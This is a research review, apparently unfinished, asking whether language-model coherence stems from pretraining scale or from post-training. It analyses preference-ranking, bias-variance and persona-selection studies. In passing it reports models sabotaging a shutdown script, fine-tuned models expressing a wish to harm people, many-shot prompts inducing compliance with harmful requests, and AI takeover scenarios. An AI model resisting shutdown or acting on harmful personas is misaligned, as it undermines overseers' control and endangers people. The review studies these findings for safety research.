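# Does language model coherence come from pretraining scale or from post-training?

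## How a language model is trained, and what coherence means here

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are language models that have had further training beyond text prediction. In research on such systems, coherence is the degree to which a model's answers or choices fit together as those of one agent. Larger models often look more coherent than smaller ones, but the larger models in these comparisons have usually also had extensive training as assistants, so it is hard to tell whether size or assistant training explains the difference.

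### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text, including web pages, books, code and academic papers. At each position, the training software compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p(next token | text so far). A token the model gave a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6, and a token it gave a probability of one has a loss of zero. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, summarise earlier work on how this loss falls with model size: roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant estimated from experiments. "Pretraining scale" means the number of parameters and the amount of data and compute used in this stage.

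Pretraining alone produces a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the method of multiplication. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some model of Obama, and to continue a forum thread, it needs some model of the people arguing in it. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters a model can write as.

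Few developers publish what happens at every later step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. It documents one family of models, at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the raw text to the finished assistants. Pretraining ran over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter phase of 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a phase on long documents. The institute included example instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token phase to prepare the model for later training. The base model had therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, which matters when treating a base model as untouched by assistant training.

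Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Training still minimises the next-token loss, normally counted over the answer only, so the model learns to answer requests by predicting what a good assistant would write.

Preference tuning then changes which answers the model tends to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. It uses pairs in which one answer was judged better, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the worse one, compared with the probabilities the model gave them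 before this training. Both methods push the model towards the content, tone and length that the judges preferred.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards results that can be checked, rather than responses a judge prefers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, whatever steps led to the result. Models trained heavily this way typically write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

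The stages pull in different directions, as the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show.

| Stage completed | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Precise instruction following (IFBench) | Judged chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Outcome-based RL, 750 steps | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
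| Outcome-based RL, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

Preference tuning raised chat quality by nearly ten points. The longer run of reinforcement learning then erased that gain, while instruction following doubled. Because the stages of post-training can have such different effects, saying that post-training makes models more coherent leaves open which stage is responsible.

Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. One influential view, which Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, is that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested something close to this on six base models and their post-trained versions, by checking whether a simple classifier could read a fact off the model's internal states and whether the model's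 own answers used it. The information was largely there before post-training. Post-training made answers worse on average when the question was whether a human or an AI had written a German text, but it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong about whether a negated statement was true. Post-training can therefore add little knowledge and still greatly change a model's answers, which are what measures of coherence use.

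### One question, two models

The question "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" appears in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a study of how far prompting alone can turn a base model into an assistant. A post-trained model answers it by listing solar, wind, and so on. A base model continues it as text in a document, and many kinds of document could contain that question. The paper reports that a base model tends to repeat the question, write more questions after it (as in an exam paper), add background to it, or answer it badly.

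*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of judged comparisons against its instruction-tuned version. A version trained on answers alone, with the questions removed, won 43.3%. This version came close to the instruction-tuned model without any post-training on requests paired with their answers, so the base model must already have had most of the ability to match answers to requests, but it did not consistently respond to requests by answering them.

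A prompt can supply some of that. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which the developer puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the base model continues in the same character. The label at the end of the prompt largely determines whose turn the model writes. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), a study of how to imitate human users, researchers gave base models a Reddit thread that broke off after a username, or a chat that broke off after the user's label, with no instructions. The model then wrote the next post as that Reddit user, or the next message as the human in the chat. If the same chat ends on the assistant's label, the model writes the assistant's reply.

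If a base model is asked who it is without any other context, the question doesn't specify a speaker. One run may produce a teenager on a forum, another a character in a novel, and another a chatbot. Each reply can make sense for its speaker, but together they contradict one another. Post-training makes one character, the assistant persona, the default speaker. The persona selection account (Marks and colleagues) holds that this character is one of those the model learned in pretraining.

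### Three things called coherence

The rest of this report uses "coherence" in three senses, and results about one do not carry over to the others. It leaves out a fourth sense used in some papers, in which a single reply is coherent if it is intelligible and free of obvious confusion.

Repeat consistency means giving compatible answers when the same question is asked again. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) call two responses incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both, so answers can differ in wording and still be compatible. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "Who are you? Describe yourself." twenty times and got the same position every time, whereas a copy further trained on insecure code gave answers describing five incompatible identities.

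A model's answers can vary for reasons other than incoherence, and Graham and colleagues name two. First, the question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently on different runs. For example, some models told to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down sabotaged the shutdown script, but most of this sabotage disappeared in later tests once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. Second, the model may be indifferent. Asked to choose which nation's citizens to save, a model with no preference still has to name one. When another group of researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues therefore use short, clear questions that are either high-stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. They concede that no independent check confirms that a given question avoids both problems.

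Stability under rephrasing means that a model's answer stays the same when the wording or framing changes in a way that should make no difference. A model fails if it gives the correct boiling point of water when asked plainly but a different figure when promised a reward. Graham and colleagues tested this with twenty short factual questions, each asked neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment. Among the earlier studies they review, Elazar and colleagues tested in 2021 whether factual answers stay the same when questions are reworded, and Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that answers to political questionnaires are unstable and shift again when the model may reply in its own words. Stability is an odd requirement for a base model, because the wording of a question is evidence about what kind of document it appears in and who is likely to answer, so rewording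 the question can change who the likely speaker is.

Preference coherence means making choices that fit one ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a definition from decision theory, which calls preferences coherent if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). When both hold, one can give every outcome x a number U(x), its utility, such that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. If a model picks a parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a piano and the piano over the parrot, its choices form a cycle and fit no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two states of the world, ask which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply.

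A ranking that fits a fixed list of choices may fit only because of which choices are on the list. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites an argument common among philosophers that such rankings are easy to construct, and proposes a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A has more of whatever made it attractive. A model that prefers £100 to the parrot but the parrot to £200 fails, assuming it prefers £200 to £100.

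A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. If it repeats the parrot, bicycle and piano cycle identically on every run, it has perfect repeat consistency but no coherent preferences. A model that always answers "A" is also perfectly consistent across runs, but its choices reverse when the options are swapped, which is why Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders. But when a model is indifferent between two options, its forced choices will vary between runs even if its values are coherent.

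### The question

When a large chat model is more consistent than a small one, did its size do it, or its post-training?

Either pretraining scale or post-training could make a model coherent. A larger model has learned more, and when it knows the right answer to a question, it should give the same answer across runs, whichever character it is playing. Post-training determines which character the model plays, which should matter most for questions about identity, values and preferences, where the answer depends on the character. The two effects could also reinforce each other if a larger base model contains a fuller version of the character that post-training makes the default.

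Separating the effects of pretraining scale and post-training takes experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. The simplest is to compare a base model with a post-trained model made from it, since both share the same pretraining. Often the models needed for this comparison are unavailable. Ettinger and colleagues point out, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base version. The amount of post-training also varies, so its effect can't be treated as constant. Extending the reinforcement learning of the Olmo model from 750 to 2,300 steps took 21 days on 224 graphics processors, about 12% of the processor time of the main pretraining run. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, says that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that the company expects this to continue. Newer models thus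 tend to differ from older ones in both pretraining scale and post-training.

The answer matters to the debate about the dangers of AI because coherent and incoherent systems fail in different ways. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards the wrong result, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. An AI whose failures are mostly bias might pursue a wrong goal steadily and competently, and even seize power to achieve it. One whose failures are mostly variance causes something closer to industrial accidents. They also argue that a language model before reinforcement learning is not an optimiser of anything and has to be trained into one. Pretraining scale grows when companies buy more chips and data, while post-training depends on what developers decide to reward and how strongly. If coherence comes from scale, the next, larger model should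 be more coherent whether or not anyone intended it.

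## What the scaling studies show, and what they leave uncontrolled

The two main papers in the argument about size and coherence appear to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models come closer to fitting a single ranking. Hägele and colleagues found that on hard questions the errors of larger models tend to become more random. Neither result settles whether pretraining scale makes a model coherent, because the language models in both papers had already been post-trained.

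### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Others include a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and Japanese citizenship for a group of AIs. In the forced A-or-B format, they showed the model each selected pair twenty times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each option. A model that picked the kayak 18 times out of 20 has a 90% preference for it.

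Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To limit the number of questions, the researchers asked each model about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7%. They fitted a provisional ranking to the first answers, then chose new pairs of outcomes that ranked close together and had appeared in few comparisons. They tested the final ranking on separate pairs drawn at random.

The ranking comes from a Thurstonian model, a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s to analyse people's comparisons. It assumes that the value of an outcome to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next around an average. Outcome x has an average value μx and a variance σx², and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

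P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal (bell) curve, which converts the gap between two averages into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. Suppose a parrot has an average value of 1, a bicycle 0 and a piano −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will pick the parrot over the bicycle 84% of the time, the bicycle over the piano 84% of the time, and the parrot over the piano 98% of the time. If the model kept the first two preferences but usually picked the piano over the parrot, no set of averages would fit, because each would have to exceed the next in a circle. A fitting program adjusts 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The remaining gap measures how far the model's preferences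 are from coherent.

The February 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* used three measures. Fit loss is the remaining gap between the model's choices and the fitted ranking's predictions, so lower is better. Confidence is the average share of choices that go to the more popular option in each pair, so a 90–10 split counts as 90% and an even split as 50%. Cycle probability is the chance that a model's choices among three random outcomes form a cycle. The version later published at NeurIPS replaced fit loss with fit accuracy, the share of unseen choices that the ranking predicts correctly.

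The NeurIPS version also includes a baseline that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. Its confidence was 58.7%, which is above 50% because twenty flips seldom split exactly ten and ten. The fitted ranking predicted 50.3% of its choices, and the chance of a cycle was about a third. For GPT-4o the figures were 90.3%, 92.0% and about 2.5%. (The paper gives the cycle probabilities as logarithms, converted here assuming base 10, as in the charts of the earlier version.) Random answers therefore do badly on this test, so a good fit is informative.

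Mazeika and colleagues ran the test on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and plotted each measure against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the February version, MMLU accuracy correlated at −76.7% with fit loss, 80.0% with confidence and −78.7% with the logarithm of the cycle probability. Squaring these correlations gives about 0.6, so MMLU accuracy accounts for roughly 60% of the variance between models on each measure. In the NeurIPS version, MMLU accuracy has a similar correlation with fit accuracy, 75.6%.

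The paper also reports that cycles drop below 1% in the largest models. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 2.5%, since GPT-4o had the highest MMLU score of the 21 models the researchers ranked on that benchmark. The claim can hold only for some of the others. Still, 2.5% is far below the one-third rate expected from random choices.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. However, Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, which found that models' stated preferences do not predict their behavior on real tasks. They also report that models at every capability level often fail the improved-option test from Ajayi and colleagues.

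Mazeika and colleagues also compared different models' fitted rankings of the 500 outcomes and found that those of more capable models were more alike. The spread between a model and its four nearest neighbours in MMLU accuracy had a correlation of −97.6% with MMLU accuracy. The correlation is this strong partly because adjacent groups of neighbours share most of their members and can't differ much. Noise may also contribute. If half of a small model's ranking is random, it will look unlike every other ranking even when the underlying values are the same. Rankings would then grow more alike as models became more coherent, whether or not their values had moved closer together.

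The researchers hypothesize that pretraining data drives this convergence, because developers train on largely overlapping text, but they did not test this by varying the data. Post-training could also explain it. Companies train their models to be helpful, polite assistants that avoid causing harm, and models that share a character would tend to rank outcomes alike. Base models could help decide between the two explanations. If overlapping pretraining data is responsible, their rankings should also converge as the models get larger.

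### What the horizontal axis measures

The paper's main claim is that coherent preferences emerge with scale, but its charts plot MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis, and a model with more parameters can have a lower score. In the paper's ordering by MMLU, Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B ranks below Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, which have a fraction of its parameters. Qwen2.5 14B ranks above Gemma 2 27B.

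That does not refute the claim, since pretraining scale includes data and compute, and newer small models may have had far more of both per parameter than older large ones. A bigger problem is that post-training can also change MMLU accuracy. The study includes Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have the same number of parameters. Meta presented Llama 3.3 as the product of newer post-training methods, and it ranks two places higher on MMLU, although the ranking doesn't show how large the difference is. If its preferences were also more coherent, an effect of post-training would look like an effect of scale in the charts. Comparing the two models directly would be a small test of the effect of post-training at a fixed size.

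An appendix to *Utility Engineering* lists the models used in most of the experiments and calls them chat models. There are 28 open models, ten more than the main text counts, and 5 proprietary ones. Every open model has "Chat", "Instruct" or "it" (for instruction-tuned) in its name, and the proprietary models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) are all commercial assistants. The list contains no base models, so the correlations describe how preference coherence changes with capability among models that have all had post-training. The amount of post-training probably differs a good deal between them, since they come from seven developers and several generations.

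The same list includes seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from one company and one generation. A trend within this family would be a better comparison than the published correlations, which pool all the families, because the post-training recipe would be roughly constant. It would still cover only post-trained models.

MMLU and the preference test both ask a model to read several options and pick one by its letter, so a model that can't do this reliably will score badly on both. Instruction tuning trains this skill directly. A small model might therefore get a low preference score because it struggles with the format, regardless of its preferences.

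Mazeika and colleagues found a version of this. Some models, more often smaller ones, kept answering "A" or kept answering "B" regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, makes the fitted ranking predict unseen choices much better. Their interpretation is plausible for GPT-4o, which leans towards "A" only on pairs where it has no strong preference. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, because it replaces answers that depend on position with ties. A model with half a billion parameters that answered "A" to almost everything might not be comparing the outcomes at all, and the method would still record it as indifferent. Some of the rise in confidence with MMLU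 accuracy could therefore come from models getting better at using the options.

The researchers checked whether surface changes alter a model's ranking. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered spelling and punctuation, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question inside long software-engineering logs. The rankings stayed strongly correlated throughout. They report these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are both post-trained and fairly capable, so the checks don't show whether the weakest models on the chart have stable rankings.

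They also trained a simple classifier to read an outcome's fitted value off the internal states of three Llama models. It performed close to chance on Llama 3.2 1B and better on the larger models, up to Llama 3.3 70B. This is evidence that the rankings are not purely a by-product of the answer format. But all three models are again instruction-tuned, and they come from three different releases.

One experiment in the paper holds size and pretraining fixed. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,196 preference questions to reproduce the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Six simulated citizens, with profiles from US census data, voted on each question, and another Llama model supplied their answers. On questions left out of the training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, it named its own top-ranked option 30.0%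 of the time, down from 36.6%. These results don't show how well the model's choices fit a ranking. But a short stretch of post-training changed its stated preferences considerably, which makes it harder to argue that preferences are mostly settled in pretraining.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from a conjecture that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the paper, published in 2023: as agents become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. To test it on language models, Hägele and colleagues asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias (consistent error) and variance (scatter between attempts):

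error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this split to many models trained on different samples of data. The paper instead keeps the model fixed and measures how its answers vary across repeated samples and, on the multiple-choice tests, across different example questions in the prompt. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

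Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a bias term of 8 and a variance of 2, which gives an error-incoherence of 20%. A larger model with a bias term of 1 and a variance of 1 has an error-incoherence of 50%. The larger model is more incoherent on this measure, even though it has a fifth of the total error and half the variance.

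The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MMLU, the science benchmark GPQA, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a set of AI safety questions. Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance, rose when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer partly because questions are harder, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. In the Qwen3 family, the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence on GPQA was nearly identical at every model size, which suggests that size mattered little for this measure at a given length.

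To test the effect of size, the researchers used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call the rising trend noisy. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove error-incoherence, and say its relation to size depends on the experiment.

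This comparison is cleaner than the pooled correlations in *Utility Engineering* because the Qwen3 models share an architecture and the researchers compare them by parameter count. But all of the models ran with reasoning switched on, a behaviour that comes from post-training. The experiment can show how size affects post-trained models, but it includes no base models to test whether size has the same effect without post-training.

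Another experiment in the paper used no assistant training, so the networks saw no chat transcripts or human preferences. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch at several sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface here was a bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Each network read the current position as text and predicted the next step, also as text. As the networks grew, variance came to dominate their error, so bias must have shrunk faster than variance. Size can therefore change the make-up of a network's errors without post-training.

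How far this carries over to language models is doubtful. The networks learned one numerical task with a well-defined target at every step. They had no library of characters to draw on and no questions about values or identity to answer, so the experiment cannot show whether predicting more text makes a model more coherent in the senses that matter here. It does isolate size, which the other experiments in the paper do not. (The paper also reports a survey in which people judged the more intelligent AI models, animals, organisations and well-known humans to be the less coherent ones. That is evidence about people's impressions, and it has no bearing on how a language model's training affects it.)

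### The same answers, measured again

In an appendix, Graham and colleagues re-examined what error-incoherence rewards. Their analysis covers the multiple-choice tests on open models, where each answer is a single letter. The calculation assigns the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter a probability of 10⁻¹², to keep the logarithms finite. A wrong answer therefore gets a penalty of −log(10⁻¹²), about 27.6. To find the model's central answer, the code averages the log probabilities over all the samples and converts the result back into probabilities.

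If a model answers a question correctly 8 times out of 9, the correct letter has an average log-probability of about −3.1 across the samples, and the wrong letter has one of about −24.6. Because of this gap, the central answer puts virtually all its probability on the correct letter. The bias is therefore zero, and all of the error counts as variance.

Graham and colleagues give formulas that closely track the original code. Write g for the share of samples with the correct answer, m for the share with the model's most common answer, and L for 27.6:

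error ≈ (1 − g)L

bias² ≈ (m − g)L

variance ≈ (1 − m)L

For a single question, error-incoherence is then about (1 − m)/(1 − g). When the most common answer is correct, m equals g, so the measure is about 1 however rarely the model makes a mistake. Running the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question gave the results in the table below. The second column follows from the counts.

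| Answers (correct / wrong B / wrong C) | Share of answers that differ from the most common one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 1 / 0 | 11% | 1.000 |
| 1 / 8 / 0 | 11% | 0.125 |
| 4 / 3 / 2 | 56% | 0.997 |
| 3 / 3 / 3 | 67% | 0.940 |

A model that is right 8 times out of 9 is as consistent as one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9. But the model that is usually right gets the maximum incoherence score, slightly worse than a model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options.

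The share of random error is relevant to the question Hägele and colleagues were asking, which was whether AI failures will resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal or an industrial accident. If a model is right 8 times out of 9, all of its errors are one-off slips, which matters for predicting what its remaining failures will look like. But the metric is misleading as a measure of how consistent a model is, and their paper also describes larger models as "often more incoherent".

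The same problem affects sets of questions, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets four questions wrong every time and each of the other six wrong twice, so it has 52 wrong answers, 12 of which differ from its most common answer. Its error-incoherence is 12/52, or 0.23. A larger model gets the first four questions right every time and each of the other six wrong once. All 6 of its wrong answers differ from its most common answer, so its error-incoherence is 1.0. The larger model makes half as many inconsistent errors, but its measured incoherence is more than four times as high, mostly because it has no consistent errors to increase the denominator.

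Graham and colleagues then measured real answers in four other ways. Answer entropy rises as answers spread over more options. Self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ, and flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. Lapse rate, the only one of the four that uses the correct answer, is how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. Graham and colleagues applied these measures to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, using the hardest fifth of MMLU for each family. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but the other four measures were lower in the largest model in every family. They report the same pattern on GPQA.

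The reanalysis removes most of the apparent conflict with Mazeika and colleagues, because larger models in the same family give steadier answers on ordinary measures of repeat consistency. But it compares only the smallest and largest models in each family, so a middle-sized model might break the trend. It also does not address the optimiser networks or the finding about reasoning length on the commercial models, for which Hägele and colleagues used a different answer format.

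It also leaves post-training uncontrolled. Graham and colleagues identified the hardest questions by how long the largest model in each family reasoned about them, so they too appear to have compared post-trained models. MMLU questions also have correct answers, so a larger model's greater knowledge alone would make it more consistent on them. These measurements don't cover whether size makes a model more consistent when it has to say who it is or what it values.

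### Crossing size with post-training

An experiment that separates the effects of pretraining scale and post-training needs to compare at least four models on the same test: a small base model, a large base model, and a post-trained version of each. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Base model | Post-trained model | Gain from post-training |
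|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Large | 25 | 80 | 55 |
| Gain from size | 5 | 30 | |

A study of only the post-trained models would find that size adds 30 points, while a study of only the base models would find that it adds 5. The 25-point difference is an interaction, a gain that appears only when a model is both large and post-trained. It is (80 − 50) − (25 − 20), or equally (80 − 25) − (50 − 20). The large post-trained model scores 60 points higher than the small base model. Size by itself accounts for 5 of those points and post-training by itself for 30. The remaining 25 require both, so assigning them to either cause alone would be arbitrary.

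This kind of interaction is plausible if, as suggested earlier, a larger base model contains a fuller version of the assistant character. A larger model may also learn more from each training example.

The figure of 30 is right for predicting how coherent the next, larger assistant will be if its developer keeps the same post-training. The figure of 5 is right for judging whether a system trained only to predict text would become coherent as it grew. Neither is reliable for someone who expects developers to change their post-training. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherent preferences emerge with scale, which suggests the second use, but their data are relevant to the first.

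Even the 30-point gap measures the effect of size only if both models had the same post-training. Suppose the large model had also received much heavier post-training, and would have scored 65 with the small model's recipe. Then size would account for 15 of the 30 points and post-training for the other 15. This is a serious possibility for the models in *Utility Engineering*, which range from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. It is less of a worry within one model family, though developers may use different recipes at different sizes.

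The published scaling studies fill in only part of such a table. The correlations in *Utility Engineering*, the Qwen3 results and apparently the families that Graham and colleagues re-measured all belong in the post-trained column. The optimiser networks vary in size without any post-training, but they are not language models, so they belong in neither column. The narrow fine-tunes that Graham and colleagues made from GPT-4.1 vary post-training at a single size, and show that it can raise or lower consistency. A test that crosses size, reasoning and post-training would need at least eight models, since each factor doubles the number of cells.

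In a crossed design, whether size and post-training appear to interact can depend on how gains are measured. Suppose size takes base models from 10% to 20% on some test and post-trained models from 50% to 69%. The gains are 10 and 19 percentage points, which looks like an interaction. But size multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.25 in both cases, so the interaction disappears when gains are measured in odds. The interaction in the table above remains, since size multiplies the odds by 1.3 for the base models and by 4 for the post-trained ones, but smaller interactions may not.

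On the 175 questions that Graham and colleagues wrote, 16 commercial models, including small ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano, averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. Because small models already score nearly perfectly, the test leaves little room to measure how much size improves consistency.

Low scores are especially hard to interpret for base models. The 20 and 25 in the table might mean that base models are incoherent, or that the test cannot measure their coherence. A base model may respond to "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'" by writing a third option or another question, and it would then score close to the coin-flipping program whatever the characters it simulates would choose. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. But if the prompt does not say who is answering, the model spreads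 its probability over all the characters who might be, so an even split could come from one indifferent character or from many with firm but conflicting preferences.

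## How post-training could raise coherence by selecting one persona

If a base model splits evenly between options because its many characters disagree, post-training could make it more coherent by getting one of those characters to answer nearly every time, without teaching it anything new about the options. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes how that might happen. They wrote it to predict how AI assistants behave and discuss coherence only in passing, so applying it to coherence takes some further reasoning.

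### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the core idea is original. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer using the name janus argued that a model trained to predict text simulates whatever characters the text calls for. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related argument in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles.

In the 2026 version, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, which is a set of characters with a weight on each. The assistant in a chat transcript could be any of many characters, including helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Post-training acts as evidence about which one it is. Training the model to give a certain answer to a request adds weight to the characters who would have given that answer and reduces the weight on the rest. One can then predict how the finished system will behave by asking what the assistant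 character would do.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives a simple model of how post-training could select one persona. If persona k starts with weight w_k and would give the trained answer with probability p_k, its new weight is proportional to w_k × p_k. If three personas start with equal weights, and each of three training examples is twice as likely to come from the first persona as from either of the others, the first gains on the others by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Real post-training adjusts billions of parameters and never computes this formula, and Marks and colleagues think the results they review don't support treating training strictly as updating on evidence.

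They also deny that post-training must produce a single coherent character. It leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation keeps shifting. For instance, a long prompt full of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests can get a model to comply with another. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence about what this particular assistant is like.

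Marks and colleagues draw their best evidence from narrow training that changes behaviour broadly. When other researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who writes such code without being asked might be malicious, subversive or habitually sarcastic, so the training makes the model more likely to act as any of these characters. If the request in the training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers no longer have this effect, because they show only a willingness to follow instructions. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and put the number of US states at 38.

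Examples of insecure code fit several characters at once, so under the persona-selection account, training on them should spread probability across those characters. This fits the five incompatible identities that Graham and colleagues got from a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. The account therefore predicts that post-training can raise or lower coherence, depending on how clearly the examples point to one character.

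The behavioural evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, which no developer would have rewarded but which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Both cases show the assistant character borrowing from pretraining text, but they don't show that post-training concentrated the model on that character.

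Researchers have tested the claim that post-training selects characters more than it builds them by studying the networks' internals. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and find that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on its post-trained version. In one study, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In copies of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, one feature strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Marks and colleagues caution that the evidence may be tilted towards their own theory, because inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones and so easier to find.

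Later work supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted internal directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints and found that adding them to the post-trained model's activations still changed its behaviour. Post-training changed how strong the traits were, and most of the suppression happened during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned models. But the presence of these features in base models does not show that post-training only selects among them.

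An experiment on pretraining data suggests that a base model's behaviour might not show everything it has learned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil values in a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap between the training recipes appeared only after post-training. This resembles the interaction in the invented four-model table, except that the pretraining data changes instead of the model's size.

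### Whether the persona is all there is

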